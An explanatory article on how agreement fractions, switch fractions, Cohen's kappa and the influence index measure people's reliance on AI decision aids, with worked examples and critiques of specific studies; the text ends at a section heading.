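# Agreement and switch rates as measures of reliance on decision aids

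## What is recorded when a person decides with an aid

Agreement fraction and switch fraction measure how far people rely on a decision aid, a system (now usually a machine-learning model) that recommends an answer which a person may accept or reject. Researchers in human–computer interaction use them in experiments on classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few categories, such as approving or refusing a loan, calling a tumour malignant or benign, or picking one of four options in a reasoning test. Researchers cannot observe reliance directly, so they infer it by counting people's choices. The same choices can support very different estimates, depending on what the experiment recorded and which trials go into the denominator.

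For example, a radiologist looks at a scan and marks it benign. The screen then shows the aid's label, malignant. She looks again and answers malignant. This trial produces three records: her *initial decision* (benign), the *advice* (malignant) and her *final decision* (malignant). Together they show that she switched from her own answer to the aid's. Telling whether she was right to switch requires a fourth record, the correct answer, which comes from outside the trial, for instance from a biopsy.

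### Sequential and concurrent protocols

In a *sequential protocol*, the experiment asks for a decision, shows the advice and then asks again. Psychologists who study how people take advice from one another call this a judge–advisor system, where the "judge" is the person who decides. In a *concurrent protocol*, the advice appears with the case and the person answers once. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* lists two other timings, advice on demand and advice after a delay. The main distinction for counting is whether the experiment recorded a decision before showing the advice.

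A concurrent trial has no initial decision. If the radiologist sees the scan and the aid's label together and answers malignant, she may have followed the aid, or she may have been about to answer malignant anyway. No analysis of that trial alone can show which. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses data with and without initial decisions. When it has them, it identifies the trials on which the advice contradicted the participant and examines what each participant did next. For the other data, it compares the group's average decisions, case by case, with those of a control group that worked without the aid. This comparison gives an estimate for the group but doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

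The sequential protocol does not record what the person would have decided with the advice in view from the start, and asking for a first answer probably affects the final one. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", which are devices for making people think before they accept a recommendation. One of the three devices they tried was to have people answer first and then let them update. The devices reduced the acceptance of wrong advice. A study that uses the sequential protocol to measure reliance may therefore also lower it, and its figures could understate how readily people would follow the same aid in a clinic where the label is on the screen from the start.

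He and colleagues nevertheless use the sequential protocol, citing findings that people tend to reach their own view before considering whether to take the system's advice. If so, the protocol only records a step that happens anyway. How far this holds presumably depends on the task and on how rushed people are.

### Reliance is what people do

This literature distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses the usual definitions of trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on what that party advises. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and adds that trust is only one reason people rely on aids. They also do so to save time and reduce work. A tired radiologist at the end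 of a long list may accept labels from an aid that she doesn't think much of, and a colleague who admires the aid may still overrule it on a scan that looks obvious to him.

An experiment can record both reliance and trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants made an initial decision, saw the aid's advice and stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned whether they and the aid had been right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 10. The two decisions provide evidence of reliance, which the trust rating alone does not measure. With both kinds of data, the researchers could study how one affects the other.

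A person over-relies on an aid by following wrong advice and under-relies on it by rejecting right advice. Experiments measure these errors in several ways, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews and compares. Suppose a radiologist misses a tumour, the aid misses it too, and she keeps her answer. One scheme counts that trial as over-reliance, while another leaves it out because she made the mistake before the aid gave its advice.

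### Why categories need their own counts

Much research on advice concerns numbers, such as sales forecasts, and there the standard measure is *weight of advice*. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) defines it as the fraction of the distance from the initial forecast to the recommendation that the revised forecast covers. A forecaster who starts at 100, sees a recommendation of 150 and settles on 120 has moved 20 units out of 50, for a weight of 0.4. Averages in that study came out close to this: 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. (Anyone who looks up the formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis should know that the ratio there is upside down.)

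A categorical judgment has no middle ground, so a radiologist can't move two fifths of the way from benign to malignant. Her confidence may shift by about that much, but unless the experiment measures confidence, the trial is recorded only as advice adopted or not adopted. The degree of reliance can therefore be measured only across many trials, as the share in which the advice was adopted. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that, of the measures in common use, only weight of advice can be applied to numerical estimates. Weight of advice can't be applied to categories, however, because it measures how far a person moves toward the advice, and there is no such distance between categories.

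Two people who forecast sales independently will seldom name the same figure, but two people who answer a yes/no question independently will often give the same answer, and will do so most of the time if both are any good at the task. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* dropped the rounds on which forecast and recommendation lay less than five units apart, because the forecast had little room to move toward the recommendation. The equivalent step with categories is to drop every trial on which the initial decision already matched the advice, which can easily be most of the data. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) justifies dropping these trials on the grounds that when the two match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or followed their own judgment.

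### The two fractions

The two counts that most of this literature uses come as a pair from Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Their participants, recruited online, read about a real speed-dating encounter and predicted whether one of the two people would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's yes/no prediction and could revise their own. For each participant the researchers computed:

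*agreement fraction* = trials whose final decision matches the advice ÷ all trials

*switch fraction* = trials that begin in disagreement with the advice and end in agreement with it ÷ all trials that begin in disagreement

A researcher can compute the agreement fraction under either protocol because it requires only the advice and the final decision. The switch fraction also requires the initial decision, which in practice means using a sequential protocol. Neither formula includes the correct answer, so a participant who adopts every wrong recommendation can get the same two scores as one who adopts every right one.

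The numerator of the switch fraction counts only changes that end at the advice. With two categories this restriction makes no difference, because anyone who disagrees with the aid and then changes their answer must adopt the aid's. It matters in the study by He and colleagues, whose participants answered logic questions with four options. A participant could start with B, see the aid recommend C and settle on D. The switch fraction doesn't count that change, even though it came after the advice and perhaps because of it. Summaries sometimes omit this restriction. Raees and Papangelis, for example, describe the switch fraction in their main text as how often users change their initial decision after seeing the advice, though the formula in their appendix counts only changes to the advised answer.

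The names of the two fractions have also changed. Yin and colleagues introduced them in 2019 as measures of *trust*, alongside a question that asked participants to rate their trust from one to ten. In 2023 He and colleagues cited that paper and used the same formulas, but called them measures of reliance and used a questionnaire to measure trust. Reliance is the better label because both fractions count actions. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) calls them "agreement percentage" and "switch percentage".

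It is hard to say how widely researchers use the two fractions. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments published since 2018 and kept 22 that measured *appropriate* reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. By their count, 8 of the 22 report an agreement fraction and 8 report a switch fraction, though an appendix table lists only 7 for the switch fraction. Twenty used a sequential protocol and 4 used a concurrent one, with 2 using both.

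These numbers don't describe the whole field, because the review deliberately excluded studies that measured only things like accuracy, agreement or switching, including those that relied entirely on the two fractions. This filter probably also raises the share of sequential protocols, since several of the qualifying measures require an initial decision. Going by the review's reference list, Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju are co-authors on five of the eight studies with an agreement fraction, and Shuai Ma is first author on two more, so the eight studies don't represent eight independent decisions to use that measure.

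### A worked example

The invented numbers below, which are also used later, make the two fractions easier to compare. A person works through 1,000 yes/no cases under a sequential protocol, and the correct answer is yes in half of them. The aid is right 90% of the time and the unaided person 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong on cases the aid gets wrong. Both are therefore right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the cases, and the other three combinations are calculated the same way. When both are wrong, they have given the same answer, because there are only two possible answers.

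After seeing the advice, the person never changes an answer that matches it. When the answer and the advice differ, the person switches in 72 of the 180 cases where the aid is right and in 24 of the 80 where it is wrong.

| Who is right at first | Trials | Initial decision and advice | Switches to the advice | Final decisions that match the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | agree | none possible | 720 |
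| Only the aid | 180 | disagree | 72 | 72 |
| Only the person | 80 | disagree | 24 | 24 |
| Neither | 20 | agree | none possible | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 agree, 260 disagree | 96 | 836 |

The agreement fraction is 836/1,000, or 83.6%. The switch fraction is 96/260, or 36.9%. A paper that reported only one of these fractions could describe the same person either as going along with the machine about five times out of six or as usually overruling it when it contradicts them.

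Tasks with similar agreement rates can have different switch rates. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from several AI advisers at once. When the advisers were divided, the mean agreement fraction was 0.73 on one task and 0.70 on another, but the mean switch fraction was more than a third lower on the second task (0.28, compared with 0.44 on the first). The exact values deserve some caution because participants varied a good deal, with standard deviations of around 0.3 for the switch fractions.

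The same person's behaviour yields an agreement rate of 83.6% and a switch rate of 36.9%. Both numerators include the 96 switches, but the agreement numerator also includes the 740 trials on which the person had already given the aid's answer before seeing it.

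## Agreement with the aid, and why it runs high

*Unaided agreement* is the share of trials on which decisions made without seeing the advice match it. In the worked example it is 740 trials out of 1,000, or 74%. A person who ignored the aid on every trial would still have an agreement fraction of 74%, so the observed 83.6% greatly overstates the aid's influence.

### Two judges working independently

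With two options, a person and an aid give the same answer when both are right and also when both are wrong. Call the aid's accuracy *p* and the person's accuracy *q*. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share *p·q* of the trials and both are wrong on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Adding the two gives:

*unaided agreement* = *p·q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use this formula to compare people with image-recognition networks. It uses how often each of two observers is right to give the overlap expected if they are right or wrong independently of each other.

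If the aid and the person are each right 60% of the time, they agree on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of trials, barely more than the 50% expected from two coin flips. At 90% and 80%, as in the worked example, they agree on 74%. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82%, and two at 95% agree on 90.5%. All of this agreement occurs without any reliance. Athreya and Malladi (2026) work out the 95% case in *More Accurate, Less Human*, a study of whether computer vision models group shapes and colours as people do, and conclude that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy".

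Rewriting the formula as ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½) makes it easier to interpret. If either party only guesses, one of the brackets is zero and agreement is 50%, however good the other party is. If both do better than guessing, agreement rises whenever either improves. Suppose a hospital replaces an aid that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time, while its radiologists, working alone, stay at 80%. Unaided agreement rises from 68% to 77%. An analyst who compared agreement fractions before and after might conclude that the radiologists relied more on the new aid, even if they had ignored both aids.

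### When both find the same cases hard

The arithmetic is simpler if errors are independent, but people and aids often struggle with the same cases. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted incomes with help from a model, and the cases on which the model had low confidence were also harder for the participants.

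Overlap of this kind raises agreement even if neither party's accuracy changes. Suppose the person and the aid are both right on one more case than independence would predict. Because each party's total number of right answers is fixed, the aid alone is right on one fewer case, the person alone is right on one fewer, and both are wrong on one more. They therefore agree on two more cases. In general, unaided agreement exceeds the formula's value by twice the covariance of correctness, which is the share of cases that both get right minus *p·q*. Athreya and Malladi derive the same result for models and people.

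The accuracies of the worked example, 90% and 80%, allow a wide range:

| Cases (of 1,000) that both get wrong | Cases that both get right | Unaided agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 70% |
| 20 (independent errors) | 720 | 74% |
| 50 | 750 | 80% |
| 100 | 800 | 90% |

The aid makes 100 errors and the person makes 200. If they never err on the same case, they disagree 300 times. If the person also errs on every case the aid gets wrong, they disagree 100 times. According to Geirhos and colleagues, agreement between two decision-makers with accuracies *p* and *q* can't fall below |*p* + *q* − 1| or rise above 1 − |*p* − *q*|. The final agreement of 83.6% in the worked example lies inside this range. Someone who knew only that figure and the two unaided accuracies couldn't rule out that the person had ignored the aid completely.

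Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, deliberately produced almost the full range of agreement possible at a fixed accuracy. They chose 20 speed-dating cases on which most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer, and on which the majority answer was right 14 times. They then constructed three sets of model predictions that were each right on 14 cases and said "yes" equally often, but differed in which cases they got wrong. The three sets matched the majority answer on 8, 14 and 20 cases. When the model and the majority are each right on 14 of 20 cases, 8 and 20 are the lowest and highest possible numbers of matches. In the experiment, participants' initial answers matched the three models' predictions on 44.6%, 67.3% and 90.2% of the cases.

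The overlap between people's errors and those of real systems varies with the system and the task. Geirhos and colleagues measure it with *error consistency*, a version of Cohen's kappa that is 0 when errors overlap no more than independent errors would and 1 when they overlap completely. In 2020 they found values close to zero between people and standard image-recognition networks on two of their three sets of altered images. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of vision models. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on object silhouettes, and the highest-scoring commercial models reached 0.54 to 0.59, compared with 0.489 for the average pair of people.

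Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in that test. It was right on 77.5% of the silhouettes, and people were right on 71.9%. If their errors were independent, the model and a typical person would both be right or both be wrong on about 62% of the images. The model's score of 0.589 implies about 84%. The three studies used different images, so their figures don't form a clean trend, and none of them involved giving people advice. But they suggest that an aid built on a recent model could agree with its users far more often than independent errors would predict, even before any of them relies on it.

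### More than two options

When a question has more than two options, two wrong answers may differ. A four-option question has three wrong answers. If each party's errors are spread evenly over those three, and one party's choice of wrong answer doesn't depend on the other's, their answers will match on only a third of the trials that both get wrong. With *k* options, the second term of the formula becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(*k* − 1).

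Adding options lowers unaided agreement only slightly when both judges are accurate, because they are seldom both wrong. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, agreement falls from 74% with two options to 72.7% with four. It falls from 52% to 41.3% for two judges who are each right 60% of the time, and from 50% to 25% for two who guess.

Errors are unlikely to spread evenly across the wrong options. Multiple-choice questions often contain one tempting wrong answer, and a doctor and a diagnostic program may both confuse the same two similar-looking diseases. If everyone who makes a mistake picks the same wrong option, the answers match on every trial where both are wrong, and agreement returns to its two-option value. A researcher with several options therefore needs to compare the actual answers. Geirhos and colleagues record only whether each answer was right or wrong,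 so their measure, error consistency, can't replace that comparison. Their observers chose among 16 categories, and if a person called a bear a dog and a network called it an oven, the trial would count as overlap. The 84% figure above includes any such trials, so the share of identical answers could be lower.

### What switching adds to agreement

In a sequential protocol, the agreement fraction has three parts:

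*agreement fraction* = unaided agreement + (disagreement share × switch fraction) − departures

The disagreement share is the share of all trials on which the person's initial decision differs from the advice. Departures are the share of all trials on which the person initially agrees with the aid but ends with a different decision. In the worked example, the sum is 74% + (26% × 0.369) − 0 = 83.6%.

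When a person's first answer matches the aid's and there are only two options, the person probably rarely changes it, since they would have to switch to an answer that neither had given. Some experiments don't allow the change at all. Zhang and colleagues used software that recorded a participant's prediction as final, without asking again, when it matched the model's displayed prediction.

Only the middle term counts people who moved to the aid's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the aid's recommendation when it differs from their own answer, and leaves it undefined when the two are the same. This definition excludes reliance that doesn't change a person's answer. A radiologist who accepts every label without looking at the scans relies on the aid for all 1,000 cases, including the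 740 on which she would have reached the same answer herself. Her reliance on those 740 changes how she works, but a count of answers can't detect it because her answers stay the same.

The disagreement share also determines how much the agreement fraction changes when the switch rate changes. Suppose a new display makes the person in the worked example switch on 46.9% of disagreements instead of 36.9%. Switches rise from 96 to 122 and the agreement fraction rises from 83.6% to 86.2%, so a 10-point increase in the switch rate raises the agreement fraction by 2.6 points. The next table repeats the calculation for other accuracies, assuming two options, independent errors and no departures.

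| Accuracy of aid and person | Unaided agreement | Agreement at a switch fraction of 36.9% | Increase from 10 more points of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 52% | 69.7% | 4.8 points |
| 90% and 80% | 74% | 83.6% | 2.6 points |
| 90% and 90% | 82% | 88.6% | 1.8 points |
| 95% and 95% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 0.95 points |

The agreement fraction rises and depends less on switching as the person and the aid become more accurate. In an experiment with experts and a very good aid, the rate at which people switch to the aid's answer could double while the agreement fraction rises by only three or four percentage points.

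Recent data show the same compression. On one task in *More Isn't Always Better*, mean agreement was 0.94 when the AI advisers were unanimous and 0.85 in a condition where they were divided, a gap of 9 points. The switch fractions were 0.67 and 0.38, a gap of 29 points.

A smaller effect can be just as easy to detect if the differences between participants shrink too. In that comparison, the standard deviations were 0.06 and 0.09 for agreement but 0.35 and 0.33 for switching. However, luck in the initial answers adds extra noise to the agreement fraction. Suppose the person in the worked example answers batches of 40 cases, and the aid gets 36 right in each. The number of initial matches will vary between batches with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Some of the missing matches will reappear as switches, but the remaining variation shifts the agreement fraction by about 4 points, more than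 the 2.6 points that the new display would add. Researchers can average this noise out with enough participants, but the early experiments differ greatly in how many they had.

### Two early experiments

The 2019 experiments by Yin and colleagues allow a direct comparison of the two fractions. In their first experiment, 1,994 people each made 40 speed-dating predictions. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy on earlier data, and others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All saw the same 40 cases with the same model predictions, so neither could explain differences between the groups.

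The stated accuracy affected switching more than agreement. Over the first 20 predictions, it accounted for 3.6% of the variation in agreement fractions (η² = 0.036) and 6.1% in switch fractions (η² = 0.061). Participants then learned that the model had been right on 80% of those cases. Over the remaining 20, the figures fell to 0.7% for agreement and 1.4% for switching. When the researchers compared pairs of treatments on these later predictions, they found five significant differences in switching and none in agreement.

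Their third experiment, with 1,042 people, tested the effect of observed accuracy. Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the cases so far. The model's predictions for the second half were the same for everyone. Among participants told at the start that the model was 50% accurate, the test for an effect of observed accuracy gave a p-value of 0.032 for agreement and 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ for switching. (The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if observed accuracy had no effect.) P-values don't measure effect size, but these two come from the same people and trials, so the gap between them comes from the choice of measure. A study with a quarter of the participants would probably have missed the effect if it had measured only agreement.

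An exploratory analysis in the same paper provides a more extreme case. It covers 71 people from the first experiment who had read that the model was 60% accurate and who themselves got more than 60% but less than 80% of the first 20 cases right. After they learned that the model had got 80% of those cases right, their switch fraction rose by 11 points (p = 0.006) and their agreement fraction by half a point (p = 0.721).

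Compression alone would probably have left a rise of two or three points. The rest may come from how the group was chosen. People who do well on 20 cases have usually had some luck, which also gives them more initial matches with a fairly accurate model. On the next 20 cases they are less lucky and have fewer initial matches, which would cancel part of the gain from switching. Yin and colleagues also report that 63.4% of this group had seen the same set of cases first, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets could have contributed.

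Zhang and colleagues found a starker contrast with a much smaller sample. Their participants guessed whether people in a 1994 census data set earned more than $50,000 a year, and after each guess they chose between their own answer and the model's. In the second experiment, one group saw only the model's prediction, another also saw how confident the model was, and a third saw a chart of how each attribute had contributed to the prediction. The information shown significantly affected switching (p = 0.028) but not agreement (p = 0.537).

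Each condition had nine people. Only the nine who saw the chart were new recruits, and the data for the other two conditions came from the researchers' first experiment. With 27 people in total, the agreement result is no evidence that agreement stayed the same, and the switching result could easily fail to replicate.

The paper offers a plausible reason for the contrast. In the first experiment, which had 72 participants, displaying the model's confidence increased switching mainly on cases where that confidence was above 80%. Participants seldom disagreed with the model on those cases to begin with, so the extra switching hardly changed the agreement fraction. Zhang and colleagues call the switch percentage the "stricter measure of trust" because it leaves out the trials on which the two already agreed.

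The switch fraction is sometimes more sensitive than agreement, but not always. In the first of three experiments by Lu and Yin, with 301 people, the difference between the treatments gave p = 0.006 for switching and p = 0.027 for agreement. In the second, 466 people learned that a model had been right on either 50% or 80% of earlier cases, and the effect was slightly larger on agreement (0.39 standard deviations) than on switching (0.32). Both experiments measured reliance over only ten cases per person. A participant might have disagreed with the model on three or four of them, and a switch fraction from so few trials is very noisy.

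### Where agreement is the right count

The agreement fraction does not require an initial decision, so a clinic can compute it from its ordinary records of the aid's labels and the radiologists' final answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which measures agreement this way over all trials, participants went against the AI's advice on 30.5% of trials and so agreed with it on 69.5%. The AI was right on 75% of trials.

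To measure reliance from the 69.5%, we would need to estimate how often the same people would have matched the advice unaided. A control group could provide that estimate. But the study mainly compares four versions of the interface. It found that they differed in how often people followed the advice, but not in how well people told right advice from wrong. A count over all trials can support that kind of comparison.

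Agreement is also the natural measure of what a person and an aid produce together. Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a second radiologist whenever the first one's final answer differs from the aid's label. To plan staffing, it needs to know how often that will happen. In the worked example, it happens for 164 scans in 1,000, regardless of why the other 836 answers match. The hospital couldn't calculate this number from the switch fraction of 36.9% unless it also knew how often the first radiologist and the aid disagreed at the start.

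Agreement fractions can also give a fair comparison between treatments if the cases, the advice and people's unaided skill are the same in each. Unaided agreement is then equal across groups and cancels out when one group's agreement fraction is subtracted from another's. Yin and colleagues designed their experiments around this requirement. In their second experiment, one group worked with a model right on 55% of the early cases and another with a model right on all of them. The researchers did not compare these two groups because they saw different cases. Lu and Yin held the cases and the advice constant in the part of each experiment that measured reliance, and they attribute the resulting differences to what participants had experienced earlier. In both papers, random assignment made the groups equally skilled on average.

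Without these conditions, a comparison can rank people by reliance in the wrong order. Suppose a specialist who is right 90% of the time and a trainee who is right 60% of the time use the same aid, which is right 90% of the time, and all three make independent errors on yes/no cases. The specialist ignores the aid and still has an agreement fraction of 82%, while the trainee switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements and has an agreement fraction of 79%.

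## Correcting agreement for chance

Researchers who compare two raters often correct raw agreement for chance with *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960. Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels without looking at the case, so agreement can still overstate reliance when a person and a decision aid each reach the right answer independently.

### How kappa works

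Kappa starts from the *observed agreement*, the share of trials on which two parties give the same label. In the worked example, the person's initial decisions match the advice on 74% of trials. The next quantity is the *expected agreement*, which depends only on how often each party uses each label. Assume that the person and the aid err equally often on yes cases and no cases, so that each says yes half the time. If they assigned those labels at random, both would say yes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of trials and both would say no on another 25%, for an expected agreement of 50%. The last step rescales the difference:

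*kappa* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.48. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than the label frequencies would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two clerks each refuse 90% of loan applications at random, without reading them. They both refuse 81% of the applications and both approve 1%, so they agree on 82%. Now suppose two radiologists read a set of scans, half of which show a tumour, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They also agree on 82%.

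| Pair | Observed agreement | Expected from label use | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clerks who refuse 90% at random | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Two radiologists, each 90% right | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Worked example, before the advice | 74% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Worked example, after the advice | 83.6% | 50% | 0.672 |

The clerks do not rely on each other, and neither do the radiologists. Kappa is zero for the clerks because their agreement comes from label frequencies, but it is 0.64 for the radiologists, who agree because they look at the same scans and are usually right. A radiologist's final answers could therefore have a kappa of 0.64 with an aid's labels even if she ignored the aid.

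Error consistency, as used by Geirhos and colleagues, is kappa applied to whether answers are right or wrong instead of to their labels. It also removes the agreement that arises because the person and the aid are both often right, since its expected agreement depends on their two accuracies. In the worked example, expected agreement for the person's initial decisions equals the 74% observed, so those decisions score 0. After the advice, the person is right on 848 cases, expected agreement is 77.8% and the score is 0.26.

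Error consistency is still a poor measure of reliance, because it depends on both parties making errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the score is always 0 when exactly one party is perfect, and undefined when both are. A person with a perfect aid would score 0 after switching to its answer in nine of ten disagreements, and would have no score after switching in all ten. A gap in accuracy also limits the score. If the aid is 90% accurate and the person 80%, the score can't exceed 0.62, even if the person errs on every case the aid gets wrong.

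### Subtracting the earlier agreement

A sequential protocol allows a simpler correction. The researcher calculates kappa between the initial decisions and the advice, calculates it again for the final decisions, and subtracts the first from the second. In the worked example, kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.672, a change of 0.192. A person who never changes an answer scores 0, regardless of their skill or how often they match the aid.

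Raw agreement rises from 74% before the advice to 83.6% after it. Subtracting the first figure from the second removes the agreement that already existed and leaves a difference of 9.6 percentage points. Using kappa instead only divides that difference by 0.5, which doubles it.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of difference the *influence index*. Its definition allows any chance-corrected coefficient and gives Krippendorff's alpha as the example. Alpha calculates expected agreement from the two parties' pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each party's own label frequencies. When the two parties use each label with the same frequency, as in the worked example, the two coefficients are almost identical.

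### Four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the index to four experiments with clinicians, all using a sequential protocol. Twelve radiologists looked for lesions in knee MRI scans, and seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays. In a third experiment, 21 medical professionals classified heart recordings (ECGs). In the largest, 274 specialists and trainees assessed short endoscopy videos for bleeding risk, inflammation and the severity of ulcerative colitis. The paper reports a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the samples it describes add up to 314 people.

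| Study | Cases | Aid's accuracy | Final agreement | Influence index | Appropriate influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | up to 90 | 80% | 0.81 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| ECG | 20 | 70% | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| X-ray | 12 | 78% | 0.72 | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| MRI | 120 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.59 |

The studies rank very differently on agreement and influence. Endoscopy has the highest agreement, but its index is less than half that of the X-ray study. The X-ray and MRI studies have nearly the same agreement, yet the X-ray study has the highest index and the MRI study has an index of zero. The size of the difference between groups of participants also depends on the measure. Among those who saw ECG advice without an explanation, agreement was 0.82 for novices and 0.72 for experts, while the index was 0.41 and 0.13, respectively.

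The top value, 0.27, comes from seven people who judged 12 images each. The reported rates imply that about 16 of their 84 judgments switched to the aid's answer and about four switched away from it. If the judgments were independent and both labels were equally common, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.47, which is too wide to establish that the aid influenced the orthopaedists more than the ECG participants. The paper reports much narrower intervals for parts of the same sample, such as 0.30 to 0.35 for the residents, which are hard to reconcile with so few judgments.

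Campagner and colleagues also use the index to say that the X-ray and ECG participants "benefit the most from AI advice", although the index, like the agreement and switch fractions, does not depend on whether the advice was right. In the X-ray study, the less confident participants had a higher index than the more confident ones (0.46 against 0.16), but slightly more of their changes were for the worse than for the better.

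### Appropriate influence

The paper's second measure does use the correct answer. It begins with a quantity called *appropriate reliance*, the share of all trials that fall into one of these groups:

- The person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person adopted it.
- The person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person kept their answer.
- Both were wrong, and the person changed to the right answer.
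- Both were right, the person kept their answer, and their confidence rose.
- Both were wrong, the person kept their answer, and their confidence fell.

Confidence enters the formula because advice can affect someone without changing their answer. Campagner and colleagues then correct the result for chance:

*appropriate influence* = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) ÷ (1 − expected appropriate reliance)

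This measure has the same form as kappa. A value of 1 means that every trial counted as appropriate, 0 means that the proportion of appropriate trials equals the chance baseline, and a negative value means that it is below the baseline. The baseline assumes that the person's decisions and the aid's are independent, and that confidence has a 50% chance of rising and a 50% chance of falling.

But confidence ratings often don't change, and a radiologist who starts at the top of the scale can't raise hers. In the worked example, the person responds appropriately on 128 trials, adopting right advice on 72 and resisting wrong advice on 56. Another 740 trials, on which the person and the aid agreed from the start, could also count as appropriate. With the same decisions, appropriate reliance is 49.8% if confidence moves in the appropriate direction on half of those 740 trials, and 12.8% if it never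 changes.

This probably explains much of the MRI study's score of −0.59, which Campagner and colleagues attribute to radiologists ignoring correct advice. Appropriate reliance in the study was 0.28, which together with the score implies a chance baseline of about 0.55. The radiologists' final answers were wrong, and different from the aid's, on about 14% of trials. Even if they had adopted the right advice on all of these, appropriate reliance would have reached only about 0.42, well below the baseline. Most of the shortfall must come from trials on which the radiologists and the aid were both right and confidence didn't rise.

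The ECG study has the only positive score, and it may be an artefact. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) applies the same formula to the same four experiments. Its figure for appropriate reliance on MRI, 0.27, is almost the same as in the other paper, but its ECG figure is 0.17 instead of 0.52. The description of the ECG experiment mentions no confidence ratings. Participants began and ended in agreement with the aid on about 69% of ECG trials, and half of that share is close to the 0.35 gap between the two ECG figures. A likely explanation is that one analysis gave these trials no credit and the other gave them half credit. With 0.17 and the same baseline, the ECG score would be about −0.66 instead of 0.04, and ECG would rank below MRI.

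### Prevalence, cancelled moves and room to rise

The influence index avoids the trouble with confidence ratings, but like kappa, it depends on how common each label is. Suppose the person and the aid from the worked example move to a screening clinic, where the correct answer is yes in 10% of cases instead of 50%. Each is as accurate as before on yes cases and on no cases, and the person switches at the same rates. They still agree on 740 cases before the advice and 836 after it.

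Because the correct answer is now no in most cases, the person and the aid both say no more often, and expected agreement rises from 50% to 65.4% before the advice and to 67.8% after it. Kappa rises from 0.249 before the advice to 0.490 after it. The index is therefore 0.241 instead of 0.192, a quarter higher, although the person switched on the same number of cases. Krippendorff's alpha gives nearly the same result, 0.247. The raw difference in agreement is 9.6 points in both settings, so it is safer for comparing sites where a disease is rare with sites where it is common.

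Neither version of the subtraction can distinguish switches to the aid's answer from switches away from it. If the person in the worked example also abandoned 96 answers that the aid had just confirmed, the final agreement would fall back to 74% and the index to zero, even though the person had changed 192 answers. Switches away from the aid are probably rare in general, but the MRI radiologists changed 6% of their answers and switched to the aid's answer on only 3% of trials. With two options, lesion or no lesion, the other changes must have been away from the aid's answer. The index was therefore zero even though, according to Cabitza and colleagues, the radiologists switched on 13% of the trials where the aid contradicted them.

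The MRI figures are also inconsistent. When Campagner and colleagues divide the same radiologists by expertise, confidence or skill, and by whether the advice came with an explanation, the index is positive in every group, from 0.03 to 0.18. If every group moved towards the advice, the overall index should not be zero. Either one set of figures contains an error or the paper calculated the two sets differently, so the cancellation in the overall figures is weak evidence of how often such cancellation happens in practice.

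The index also has a ceiling that depends on how much the person and the aid agreed at the start. A person who adopts every recommendation ends with a kappa of 1, so the index can't exceed 1 minus the initial kappa. In the worked example, the ceiling is 0.52. The X-ray participants initially matched the aid on about 58% of trials and the endoscopy participants on about 75%, so the X-ray index had a higher ceiling. If the person and the aid are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors and balanced labels, the initial kappa is 0.81 and the index can't exceed 0.19.

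## Switching after an initial disagreement

The switch fraction counts only trials that begin in disagreement, so someone who ignores the aid scores 0%, no matter how often their own answers match the aid's. It therefore ranks the specialist and the trainee from the earlier example correctly, with the specialist, who ignored the aid, at 0% and the trainee at 50%.

When people initially disagree with a decision aid, they can match its advice only by changing their answer, but the advice may not have caused the change. To calculate a switch rate, researchers also have to decide which changes to count and what to divide by.

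### What to divide by

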